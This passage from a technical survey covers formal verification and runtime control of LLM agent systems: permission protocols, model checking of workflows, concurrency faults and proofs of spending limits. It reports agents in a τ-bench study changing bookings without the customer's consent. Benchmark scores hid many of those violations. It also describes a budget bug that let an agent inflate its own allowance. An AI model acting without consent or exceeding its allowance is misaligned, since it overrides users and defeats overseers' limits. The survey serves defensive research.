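This description leaves out why either party would follow it. If the agents work for different companies, the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one. Pact therefore replaces fixed rules, such as "accept any price within the budget", with choices. It also lets the parties declare what they value and which facts are outside their control, such as the quality of the book. Either side can then analyse the protocol as a game before agreeing to take part.

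Gopinathan and colleagues built a solver in which each agent imagines how the other will reason. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of a good book, so a seller who expects this charges a high price for any book. With further rounds of reasoning, the buyer trusts the price less. This reproduces part of the "market for lemons", a result in economics about markets where buyers cannot judge quality before they pay.

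The work is preliminary, and the researchers have yet to formalise the language's semantics or prove that its translation into games is correct. The game analysis may help a company decide whether a protocol is worth joining, but it assumes that agents pursue their own interests, and an agent that has read a malicious message might not. A proof about permissions must therefore still allow agents to make any choice open to them.

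### Concordat

Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, applies a protocol to a single agent and its tools. The developer writes the agent as a class and specifies when the agent may use each tool and what state follows. In a refund agent, the protocol starts with an identity check. If the check succeeds, the agent may propose a refund, which a person then approves or rejects. The agent can reach the "refunded" state only through that approval.

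| When the developer defines the class | While the agent runs |
|---|---|
| Checks that at least one final state exists and that final states allow no actions | Offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state |
| Checks that the agent can reach every state | Rejects any other call before the tool runs |
| Checks that every state can lead to a final state | Asks a person for the decisions reserved for people |
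| Checks that a specialised agent respects the protocol of the original | Charges tokens and tool calls to a budget |

The checks in the left column rule out dead ends but don't show that the protocol allows only the right actions. A refund agent with a tool that leads straight from the start to "refunded" would pass the first three checks, and the fourth applies only if there is an original to compare it with. A developer still has to check the protocol itself against rules such as "no refund without approval". The guarantee for the running agent also depends on about 850 lines of Python, which have 59 unit tests but no proof of correctness.

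Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. To pressure the agents, Sikaroudi had the simulated customers refuse the first request for confirmation with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and say "yes" only if the agent asked again.

A standard agent with the policy in its prompt made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 tasks with gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent made none. In one task, a customer wanted cheaper seats for a family and lost patience when asked to confirm. The standard agent made a new booking the customer had not asked for, and the Concordat agent asked again and then made the right change. τ-bench scores would not have revealed many of these violations, because they depend mostly on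 the final state of the database. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks.

The zero is weak evidence because the test and the protocol both check for consent in the same way, by looking for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the customer's latest message. The Concordat agent could have failed only if the software had a bug. The standard agent's failures are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of its changes and found only two that could reasonably count as consent, both of them "go ahead".

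The definition is also weak. It accepts "yes, but not that one" as approval, and a single "yes" makes every tool that changes a booking available until the customer writes again, so the agent could describe one change and make another. A button that approves one exact change would be safer.

Concordat had no significant effect on the number of tasks completed, but the test was too small to rule out a modest loss. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 of 128 runs and the standard agent 112. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent ended by handing an uncooperative customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added an instruction to keep asking politely. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent passed 22 of 50 tasks and the standard agent 20, but because the model also changed, this result can't be attributed to the new instruction. With Haiku and cooperative customers,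 neither agent broke the rule, and each passed 44 of the 50 tasks.

Concordat also divides budgets between agents. If an agent with 50,000 tokens gives 20,000 to a child, its own allowance drops to 30,000, so the two together can't spend more than the original amount. An early version accepted negative numbers, so an agent could give a child −20,000 tokens and raise its own allowance to 70,000. A later version fixed this, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

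Dollar limits are less strict than token limits. Concordat does not calculate the price of a model call, so the application has to report each cost. If it reports the cost after the call, an agent with 1 cent left can still make a call that costs 4 cents. Concordat does all this accounting at run time. An affine type could let a compiler reject code that uses the same allowance twice, and some session types attach a cost to each message.

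## Model checking the coordination code

A workflow in which no agent ever gets stuck can still pay an invoice that nobody approved. To rule this out, a developer has to examine the order of events in every possible run. A model checker does so by searching through every situation that the modelled system can reach. ("Model" here means the description of the system, not the language model.)

### Transition systems

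The description takes the form of a transition system, which consists of:

- a set of states, each of them one complete situation
- one or more starting states
- the steps that lead from one state to another
- a list of the propositions that are true in each state.

A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next. For the invoice system, this means where each agent is in its code, which messages are in transit, which invoices have been approved and how much the batch has cost so far. A language model's decision is modeled as a free choice, so the state has one outgoing step for each available action. A run is any path that begins in a starting state.

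### Checking "no payment before approval" by hand

For example, a developer might add a retry step to a small workflow for one invoice because the supplier register sometimes fails to respond. The step should lead back to the look-up, but the developer connects it to the payment by mistake.

| Step | Can lead to |
|---|---|
| Read invoice | Look up supplier |
| Look up supplier | Ask approver, or Retry |
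| Retry | Pay (the mistake) |
| Ask approver | Approved, or End |
| Approved | Pay |
| Pay | End |

The checker first turns the forbidden behaviour into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the run and stores only what matters for the rule. This rule needs three states.

| State of the automaton | After "Approved" | After "Pay" | After any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
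| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The checker then combines the workflow with the automaton. Each situation is now a pair, such as (Retry, waiting), and the rule is broken if a run can reach a pair that contains "violated". The search goes outwards from the start:

1. It begins at (Read invoice, waiting).
2. The only next pair is (Look up supplier, waiting).
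3. From there it reaches (Ask approver, waiting) and (Retry, waiting).
4. Asking the approver leads to (Approved, cleared) or (End, waiting). Retrying leads to (Pay, violated), and the search stops.

The counterexample is the path to that pair: read, look up, retry, pay. If the developer connects the retry step to the look-up instead, the retry step leads to (Look up supplier, waiting), which the search has already visited and doesn't explore again. The search ends after visiting 8 of the 21 conceivable pairs, and none of those 8 contains "violated". This proves that every run of the workflow follows the rule, regardless of the number of retries.

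If the workflow goes back to read another invoice, the automaton will still be in the state "cleared", so one approval would cover the whole batch. If each invoice needs its own approval, "Read invoice" has to return the automaton to "waiting".

Checking rules about progress requires a different search. Suppose every invoice must eventually reach the end of the workflow. A run breaks this rule only by continuing forever, and if a finite system has such a run, it has one that enters a loop and repeats it, so the search is for loops. The repaired workflow has one because the run alternates between looking up and retrying if the register never responds. Limiting retries to three removes the loop but adds a counter to the state.

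### Agentproof

Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, runs such searches on workflows from four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. General-purpose checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV could do the same, but someone would have to rewrite each workflow in the checker's language. Rewriting the e-mail workflow with the forgotten connection took about 60 lines. Agentproof extracts the graph from the framework. This is easy in LangGraph, where developers list steps and connections explicitly. In CrewAI, Agentproof has to derive the connections from a list of tasks and a setting that puts the tasks in sequence or under a manager.

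Six structural checks look only at the shape of the graph.

| Check | Fault it finds |
|---|---|
| Exits are reachable | A workflow that can never finish |
| Every reachable step can reach an exit | A loop with no way out |
| No dead ends | A step that leads nowhere |
| Routers have only conditional connections | A choice that isn't one |
| A human step exists, or guards chosen tools | A sensitive tool without human review |
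| Tool steps name their tools | A step with unknown effects |

To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the graph with an automaton, as above. Developers write the rules using seven patterns, such as "never a" and "after a, eventually b". Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies, all of which fitted the patterns. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because they also designed the patterns.

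The language cannot express "no payment before approval", because it has no operators for the past and its "until" pattern cannot contain "not". A developer has to use the human-step check instead, which proves only that a person was asked. The check would still pass if the branch for rejected invoices also led to the payment.

The "deploy approval" policy, one of the 15, illustrates the danger. Its formula, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, puts the approval after the deployment. The automaton defined in the paper's appendix reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval would pass.

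Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural faults and ten lacked a human step. They warn that these are not base rates for real systems, because they wrote the workflows themselves and included faults on purpose. More tellingly, the combined search found a missing review that none of ten random runs of the same workflow had exposed.

The checks are fast enough. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, and the largest search with a policy in the 18 workflows involved 24 pairs. Extraction is a bigger concern. It found every step and connection in 27 test cases, but in LangGraph it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would therefore miss a human step called `manager_approval` and cause a false alarm. It would also count a language-model step called `humanize_reply` as human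 review, which could lead the tool to approve an unsafe workflow.

### AgentVerify

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, represents the coordination code as a finite-state machine and the language model as a free choice within it. It offers 23 templates for formulas about memory, tools, MCP calls and human involvement. One template requires a person to confirm a critical action within the next k steps. Like the deployment policy in Agentproof, it therefore accepts a confirmation that comes after the action.

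The design would allow a search of all possible runs, but in the experiment the software only checked recordings of a GPT-4-turbo-based agent working through 15 invented scenarios. The reported accuracy of 86.67% therefore measures how well the formulas recognise violations that have already happened, and doesn't cover runs that didn't occur.

The evidence is thin even for that purpose. Checking each action separately against conditions that must hold before and after it reached 80%. The gap is one scenario in 15 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). A version that monitored the agent during the run scored only 6.67%, because the violations stretched over more steps than its time limits covered. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high.

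### Plans that a language model writes

In some systems, a language model writes a new plan for each task instead of following a fixed workflow. A checker could examine each plan before the system carries it out. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tests this with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems in English.

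The language models translated each problem into input for NuSMV. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, and each action became a step with conditions and effects. An extra variable kept the actions in order, and the goal became the formula F goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly.

| Model and method | Output NuSMV could not use | Accuracy on the rest |
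|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-4o alone | – | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% |
| GPT-5 alone | – | 99.59% |

Both models did better without the checker. Translation added errors, and checking added little because a fixed plan with predictable actions has only one run. Ramani and colleagues point out that a direct judgement carries no formal guarantee, but neither does a proof about a wrong translation, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching the plan.

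*As You Wish* (2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots that avoids part of this problem. An ordinary program, not a language model, converts the finished plan into SPIN's input language. A second language model writes the temporal formula from the user's description. If SPIN finds a violation, the planning model receives the result and tries again. The formula can still be wrong, and if both models misread the user in the same way, a wrong plan will pass the check.

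### Why the number of states grows

Agentproof follows one path through one graph. In the invoice system, five agents work at the same time, so a state has to record where each one is. If each agent can be in any of 12 local states, five agents have 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations, and ten have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Storing those 62 billion at 16 bytes each would take roughly a terabyte of memory.

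Variables multiply the count. With at most 50 model calls at 4 cents each, the spending total can take 51 values, which raises the limit for five agents to about 12.7 million. A channel that holds up to three messages of two kinds has 15 possible contents. Many combinations never occur in a real run, but the checker has to search to identify them.

Symmetry reduction treats identical agents as interchangeable. If reader 1 is waiting and reader 2 is working, nothing important changes when they swap places, so the checker needs to explore only one of the two situations. For three identical readers, the checker needs only to record how many are in each local state. That gives 364 possibilities instead of 1,728, and the total for the five agents falls from 248,832 to 52,416. With eight readers among ten agents, the total falls from 62 billion to about 11 million.

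Treating the readers as identical works only if they are interchangeable. It could hide a fault if one reader has an extra tool, if the coordinator always collects reports from reader 1 first, or if a requirement mentions one reader by name.

Partial-order reduction lets the checker ignore differences in timing that have no effect. Suppose ten readers each open an e-mail, and no reader's step affects another's. They can do this in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 combinations of opened and unopened e-mails. Every order ends in the same state, so the checker can follow a single order and visit 11 combinations.

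Model calls by two readers are independent only if the budget can cover both, in which case either order adds 8 cents to the bill. If only 4 cents are left, whichever reader calls first stops the other, so the checker must try both orders.

### TraceFix

Timing faults are hard to foresee, and language models also make them when designing protocols. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model checker TLC to find and repair these faults before the agents start work. TLC checks specifications written in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems.

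1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the channels between them and the resources that only one agent may use at a time.
2. It writes the steps of each agent. Wherever an agent will have to decide something, the description offers the alternatives as "either … or".
3. TLC searches every order of steps and every decision. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents using the same resource, and for resources or messages left over at the end.
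4. If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC searches again.

All 48 test tasks eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed at the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The searches covered between 30 states and 7.7 million, and all finished within a minute. However, the number of states grew steeply with the size of the problem. In the dining philosophers problem, where neighbors share forks, it rose from 336 for three philosophers to 867,000 for seven.

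Twenty of the 29 repair attempts dealt with deadlocks. A common kind would occur in the invoice system if the coordinator expected three reports and stopped after the third. A reader whose tool failed would send a second report, which the coordinator would never collect. Every test without a failed tool would miss this fault.

The proof gives less assurance once the agents run, because nothing forces the language model to follow the verified steps in order. TraceFix copies those steps into each agent's prompt, and a monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels. In a comparison on 15 tasks, verified protocols reduced the share of runs that got stuck or went in circles from 31.1% to 14.1%. The remaining failures are consistent with the proof, because TLC did not check for endless loops and the agents could depart from the verified order.

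Under strict enforcement, where a mediator handled all messages and resources for the agents, 4.5% of runs got stuck, compared with 8.8% under the monitor. But only 44.7% of runs completed every objective, compared with 81.5%, because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

The repairs can also weaken the description. Five attempts were made because TLC ran out of time, and some of the changes simplified the retries. Xia and colleagues point out that the proof then covers less of what the original task required.

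### Agents that share memory

Besides locks and messages, agents can interfere with each other through shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that read shared data, spend seconds or minutes generating a response, and then write a result. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts a flight booking, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent books the 14th, although no component has failed.

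If agent A reads a value and agent B changes it, this fault occurs when

time A reads < time B writes < time A writes

and B's value differs from the one A read. Khan calls it stale generation and defines three more faults in TLA+.

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool that disappears before the call |
| Causal cascade | A result stays in force after the result it relied on has been cancelled |
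| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended |

TLC produced a counterexample for each fault. Khan then wrote detectors in Rust that look for these patterns in a recorded history, along with code that prevents them. Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, confirmed 274 proof obligations about the detectors and the prevention code. The detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition than the fault itself, so it may raise false alarms if the record doesn't show which results depend on which.

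Khan also found tool-effect reordering in LangGraph. When a model issues several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them all at once, so the fastest takes effect first. In one test, the correct order was to create a database, fill it and then open it to users. With gpt-4o-mini, actions took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 turns, and in some cases the system opened a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 called one tool per turn and never triggered the fault. The conversation log looked normal because LangGraph lists the results in the order the calls were issued.

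The tools' delays and effects were simulated, so the fault's rate means little, but the fault matters for the invoice workflow. If the payment agent requests "record approval" and "pay" in the same turn, the payment can run first. A search of the graph will miss this if the graph treats a whole turn as one step. Running the calls one after another removed the problem in all 33 turns that contained several calls.

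### What "no error up to a bound" leaves open

When a full search is impossible, a checker can look only at runs of up to k steps. This is bounded model checking, and it needs no list of visited states. Instead, the checker writes one formula for a solver:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ bad(s₀, …, sₖ)

A solution to the formula is a run of k steps that breaks the requirement. In the faulty invoice workflow, the payment without approval happens at the third step, so the formula has no solution with k = 2. With k = 3, the solver returns the path through the retry.

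A result of "no error" at k = 2 would have been correct but misleading. Such a result is a proof only if k is large enough to reach every state. In the repaired workflow combined with its automaton, no pair is more than five steps from the start, so k = 5 is enough. In larger systems this distance is usually unknown. An invariant can be used instead, because it covers runs of any length.

Bounds can also apply to the system itself. TraceFix allows at most three messages in each channel by default, and TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as an error, so a pass also proves that the modelled channels never need more room. The bounds in Khan's work are less informative because they leave larger systems out of the search. The largest search that finished covered 9.3 million states with two agents. With three agents, TLC had found no errors after ten minutes and more than 150 million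 states, but it had not finished. Khan describes this as "bounded confidence, not proof".

In Khan's model, an error found in a small system can also occur in a larger one, because the extra agents can stay idle. However, the absence of errors in a small system does not show that a larger one is free of them, just as the invoice budget holds for twelve agents but not for thirteen.

### How hard the problem is in general

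For a single graph written out in full, the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the size of the automaton. The problem is harder when the input describes several components separately, because the combined graph can be exponentially larger than the input. Deciding whether a fixed number of finite components can reach a bad combination is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input.

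A checker could use little memory by following one run at a time and storing only the current local states and a step counter. This would repeat a lot of work, so practical checkers store the states they have visited. The problem is hard because n components can simulate a computer with n memory cells, one component per cell. All known algorithms therefore need exponential time in the worst case, and the reductions described above help only with designs that have the right structure.

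*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) places a related problem in PSPACE: whether a given agent with limited resources is unsafe on a given input. It also notes that a verifier that can only run the agent must try every possible context before calling the agent safe.

These results depend on finite memory and a fixed number of agents; checking an unlimited number is harder. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a finite control program with bounded buffers, a call stack or external memory. Bounded buffers keep the number of states finite. A call stack can make it infinite, but a checker can still decide temporal formulas for one such agent. With unlimited external memory, an agent can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide every case. A developer can restore a finite model by summarising the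 memory, for example by recording only whether it contains text from an e-mail.

A different limit applies to questions about strategy. Suppose an attacker controls two of the readers. The company may ask whether they have a plan that gets a fraudulent invoice paid, whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this as

⟨⟨reader 1, reader 2⟩⟩ F stolen.

No algorithm can check every ATL formula on every finite system when a plan may use only what each agent can see (imperfect information) but may depend on everything that agent has seen so far (perfect recall). *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building systems whose agents simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An algorithm that could check all such systems could also determine whether any given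 program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

Some restrictions make the problem decidable again. A common one is to assume agents without memory, which fits language models badly because their prompts contain the history. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) keeps perfect recall and proves the problem decidable for systems with hierarchical observation, where agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the one below. Two readers with separate mailboxes do not form such a ranking.

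The company can usually ask the simpler question of whether any run ends in theft. An ordinary search can check this for a finite system, and if no such run exists, no strategy can produce one. The search may raise a false alarm about a theft that would require the two readers to coordinate by luck, but the company can remove that path as well.

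## Proving a limit on spending

The 63 confirmed cost overruns in *Token Budgets* come from 21 open-source agent projects and date from 2023 to 2026. The author picked GitHub projects that offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway costs, then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop". The search found 167 candidates, and 110 went into the catalogue. Besides the 63 overruns, the catalogue contains 28 reports in which maintainers acknowledge that their software lacks a working limit, 14 requests for such a limit and 5 borderline cases.

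In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user paid $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck repeatedly condensing its own conversation. In a third case, a model that monitored an agent's run used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Maintainers often fixed such faults within a day or two, but the money had already been spent.

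A second person, who hadn't seen the original labels, sorted the reports into four classes, such as "fixed bug" and "feature request". The two people agreed on 89% of the labels. They agreed far less about causes, so the counts by cause are rough. Of the 110 reports, 27 involve retry loops, 13 involve prompts that keep growing, and 11 involve several agents drawing on one budget at the same time.

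The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because it was built by searching for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems, it omits closed-source products, and nobody knows how many runs went well. A further check of 20 popular projects, chosen without those search words, found similar reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the search method created the pattern, although only one person classified these reports. The 12 in 20 figure still doesn't measure how often overruns happen, because a project with one complaint among thousands of users counts as much as a project with many complaints.

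### The limit for a fixed team

For the invoice team, the proof is one line: 5 agents × 10 calls × 4 cents = 2 dollars, well under the company's limit of 5. Most of the work lies in making sure that the three numbers are right, which depends on several assumptions:

- No agent starts another one.
- The coordination code enforces the limit of 10. If the limit appears only in the prompt, the model can ignore it.
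- Every request to the provider counts as a call. Client libraries often resend a failed request automatically. If a library does so up to twice, and the provider bills each attempt, 10 counted calls can become 30 and the total rises to 6 dollars.
- The counts survive a restart. If the coordinator crashes near the end of a batch and all the counters go back to zero, the batch can cost almost twice as much.
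- No tool makes model calls of its own. A tool that summarises documents may well do so, and no agent's counter would include them.
- A call costs at most 4 cents.

The last assumption needs its own calculation. Providers usually charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens they produce, so

cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Suppose the prices are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the coordination code refuses prompts of more than 15,000 tokens and sets an output limit of 1,000, a call costs at most 3 + 1 = 4 cents.

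Without the limit on prompts, the price would rise with each call, because an agent usually sends its whole conversation again every time. Say the first prompt has 3,000 tokens and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer. The seventh call then costs exactly 4 cents and the tenth costs 5.2 cents. The company could shorten the history, or it could add up the ten prices, which run from 1.6 to 5.2 cents in steps of 0.4 and come to 34 cents. This is less than the 40 cents in the original calculation because the early calls are cheap, even though the last three exceed the 4-cent limit. Multiplying the highest price by ten would also give a correct limit, but a looser one of 52 cents.

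Liu proves the multiplication rule for a small formal language of agent programs. An agent that takes at most n steps costs at most n times its most expensive call, so 20 steps at $0.01 cost at most $0.20. But the proof counts only one paid call per step, and a step in this language contains a model call followed by a tool call. Liu's tests allow for two calls per step, and a later example in the paper gives the limit as $0.40. A safe limit is n times the sum of the highest model call price and the highest tool call price.

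In the tests, three agents that could stop early made fewer than half the calls their worst-case limits permitted: 15 of 40, 8 of 20 and 3 of 10. Such a limit is suitable for deciding whether a batch can ever cost too much, but it is a poor forecast of the average cost.

### Deriving the limit from the code

Coordination code is rarely a single loop with a fixed limit. The number of calls may depend on how many invoices arrive, and static cost analysis works out this dependence from the code without running it. Consider a program that handles a list of invoices:

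```
process(invoices):
    if the list is empty, stop
    take the first invoice
    extract its details                    (one model call, 4 cents)
    if a field is missing, extract again   (one more call, 4 cents)
    process(the remaining invoices)
```

*Liquid Resource Types* (2020) describes the traditional two-phase method. The analyser first extracts a recurrence, an equation that gives the cost of n invoices in terms of the cost of n − 1. Here the equation, in cents, is T(n) = T(n − 1) + 8, with T(0) = 0. The analyser then solves the recurrence to get T(n) = 8n.

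Amortized analysis gets the same answer by attaching imaginary credit to the data. Let Φ(s) be the total credit in state s of the program, which may never be negative. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) explains the rule: the credit in each state must cover the cost of the next step and the credit that the following state needs. For a step from s to s′, this means

Φ(s) ≥ cost(s → s′) + Φ(s′).

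Adding up these inequalities over a whole run cancels all the intermediate values of Φ, so the total cost is at most the initial credit.

In the example, suppose each invoice is assigned q cents, so a list of n invoices has q × n cents. Handling one invoice makes its q cents available to spend and leaves q × (n − 1) for the others. The rule requires q ≥ 4 if the first extraction finds every field and q ≥ 8 if a field is missing. Which case occurs depends on the language model's output, so both conditions have to hold, and the smallest possible value of q is 8. A batch of 25 invoices therefore costs at most 2 dollars.

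A program can find q automatically. It puts an unknown amount of credit into the type of each piece of data, collects the conditions from each line of code, and looks for the smallest values that satisfy them all. Grosen (2023) explains in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* that this takes only standard type inference and a solver for linear constraints, even if the limit is not linear. The limit might be proportional to n², for instance, if the coordinator asked a model to compare every invoice with every other one to find duplicates.

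Suppose a developer changes the fifth line to "while a field is missing, extract again". Each failed attempt spends 4 cents and returns the program to the same state, so the rule would require Φ(s) ≥ 4 + Φ(s), which no finite number satisfies. The analysis finds no limit, and the developer learns about the unbounded retry loop before it spends any money.

"Amortized" means saving during cheap steps to pay for expensive ones. In the growing conversation, the agent could receive 3.4 cents for each call. It would save 1.8 cents on the first call, keep saving through the fifth, and then spend its savings. Before the tenth call it would have 1.8 cents left, which together with the last 3.4 cents is exactly the 5.2 cents it needs.

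### Credit in messages

When agents run in parallel, a message from one can make another use resources. In *Work Analysis with Resource-Aware Session Types*, Das, Hoffmann and Pfenning (2017) account for this by letting the types of messages carry credit. The credit exists only for the type checker, so it doesn't change the messages the running program sends.

Their main example is a binary counter made of a chain of processes, each holding one digit. A client sends "increment" to the process with the rightmost digit. A process that holds 0 changes it to 1. A process that holds 1 changes it to 0 and sends "increment" to the next process, like carrying a digit in written addition. One increment can therefore cause a single message or many.

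To limit the total number of messages, the researchers had the client supply 2 credits per increment, one to send the message and one to go with it. A process that changes from 0 to 1 stores the credit it receives. A process that changes from 1 to 0 already has one credit stored and receives another, so it can use one to send the next message and attach the other to it.

| Increment | Counter afterwards | Messages | Credits paid so far | Messages so far | Credits in store |
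|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The number of stored credits always equals the number of 1s in the counter. It can't be negative, so n increments cause at most 2n messages. The type checker can verify this bound by checking each process separately, because the type of the "increment" message records how much credit comes with it.

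In the invoice system, the coordinator's request to a reader could carry 40 cents of credit. In the notation of *Session Types with Arithmetic Refinements and Their Application to Work Analysis* (2020), the instruction `work {4}` would then come before each of the reader's model calls, and the checker would accept the reader only if it always has at least 4 cents left at that point. Another instruction, `pay`, transfers credit to a different process. A theorem guarantees that the total work never exceeds the system's initial credit.

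A type system that checks a budget must let processes discard unused credit. *Probabilistic Resource-Aware Session Types* (2020) explains that if processes must use every credit, the types express exact costs, and a process whose branches cost different amounts fails the check. A reader that sometimes needs a second extraction would fail for this reason. If credit is affine, meaning that a process can use it once or discard it, the types express upper limits and the reader passes.

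These types need code written in a suitable language, and Das and colleagues chose the credits by hand, leaving automation for later work. *Token Budgets* raises the more basic objection that nobody can derive a dollar limit from the code alone, because the provider determines the price of a model call afterwards. That is true, but the code does determine the maximum number of calls, and multiplying it by the assumed 4 cents per call gives a limit in dollars.

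### Budgets that cannot be copied

*Token Budgets* takes a simpler approach, with a library of about 1,180 lines in Rust, a programming language in which every value has one owner. Passing a value to a function normally hands over ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use by the previous owner. The library makes a budget into such a value. Here is how the coordinator might give a reader 40 cents, with the library's code slightly simplified and the amounts in cents:

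```rust
let (rest, for_reader) = batch.split(40)?;  // divide the budget
start_reader(for_reader);                   // hand over 40 cents
let (rest, receipt) = rest.spend(4)?;       // reserve 4 cents for a call
let (more, again) = batch.split(40)?;       // error: `batch` was moved
```

The `split` function uses up the old budget and returns two new ones that add up to it. After the first line, `batch` no longer exists, so the last line doesn't compile. Copying a budget doesn't compile either, because the type has no copy function. When the reader finishes, the coordinator can use `merge` to add what is left of the 40 cents to its own budget.

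An invariant explains why this keeps the accounts correct. Let B be the original budget, L the sum of all budgets that currently exist, and S the sum of all reservations for calls. Then

L + S ≤ B.

At the start, L = B and S = 0. A split or a merge leaves L unchanged, and `spend` moves an amount from L to S. If an agent stops and its budget disappears, L shrinks, which can only lead to underspending. The rule applies again if a reader divides its 40 cents among helpers. Concordat follows the same rule for tokens but checks it only at run time.

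The compiler doesn't track how much money a budget holds. When the program calls `spend`, the library checks by subtraction whether enough is left and rejects the call if it isn't. The cap is therefore enforced at run time, and the type protects the bookkeeping behind that check. A program could still create a second budget from nothing, so the library lets only a short list of approved files do that. The library can't stop code that contacts the provider directly, without a budget.

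The library would have been of limited use in the catalogue's own cases. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and the author estimates that the type itself addresses 12 of the 110 reports, the ones where a framework has no working budget at all. For the other 98, it only limits the damage, as any working cap would.

### Three agents and one budget

The library helps most when several agents spend at once. *Token Budgets* tested this with three child agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call was estimated at 31 units (thousandths of a cent) and actually cost 23. In the careless version, each child checked the shared budget before its call but recorded the cost only afterward, so all three went ahead.

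| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Overruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one child at a time check the budget and reserve its share. The last version spent so little because it used a much shorter prompt. The sampling temperature was zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time, so the 30 runs amount to one demonstration repeated 30 times.

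With a budget of 60 units, one call completed under the locked counter and none completed under the split budget, because each child had received only 20 units and a call had to reserve 31. Splitting can leave money in shares that are too small to use, and a shared counter avoids this.

Correct locking prevents the overrun as reliably as the Rust type does, but a developer can forget the lock and not notice until the bill arrives. Three attempts to make the equivalent mistake with the Rust type all failed to compile. With a single agent, the type loses this advantage because no other agent is spending. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also had no overruns in 30 runs.

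The invoice team's limit of 10 calls per agent already works like a split budget. Each agent has its own counter, so no two agents spend from the same budget, and the company can enforce the limit without Rust or a lock.

A step limit limits spending only if someone has calculated how much a step can cost. In another test, an agent kept retrying a task under a cap of 2 cents. LangGraph with a limit of 20 steps, CrewAI with 5 and AutoGen with 4 all exceeded the cap in 30 out of 30 runs. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had chosen these limits to fit the cap. Two tools that tracked spending also exceeded the cap every time, because they checked the total only after each call.

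### Estimating the price of a call

To refuse a call before it exceeds the budget, a program has to reserve at least as much as the call will use. The program subtracts each reservation from the remaining budget, which keeps the total reserved within the budget. If every reservation is high enough, total spending stays within the budget too. *Token Budgets* states what this guarantee requires.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
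|---|---|
| The estimate of input tokens is never too low | The provider adds text to the prompt or changes how it divides text into tokens |
| The billed output stays within the output limit | The model produces hidden reasoning tokens |
| The reported usage is never below the billed usage | The program cancels an answer halfway and never receives the final figures |
| Prices stay the same during the run | The provider raises them |

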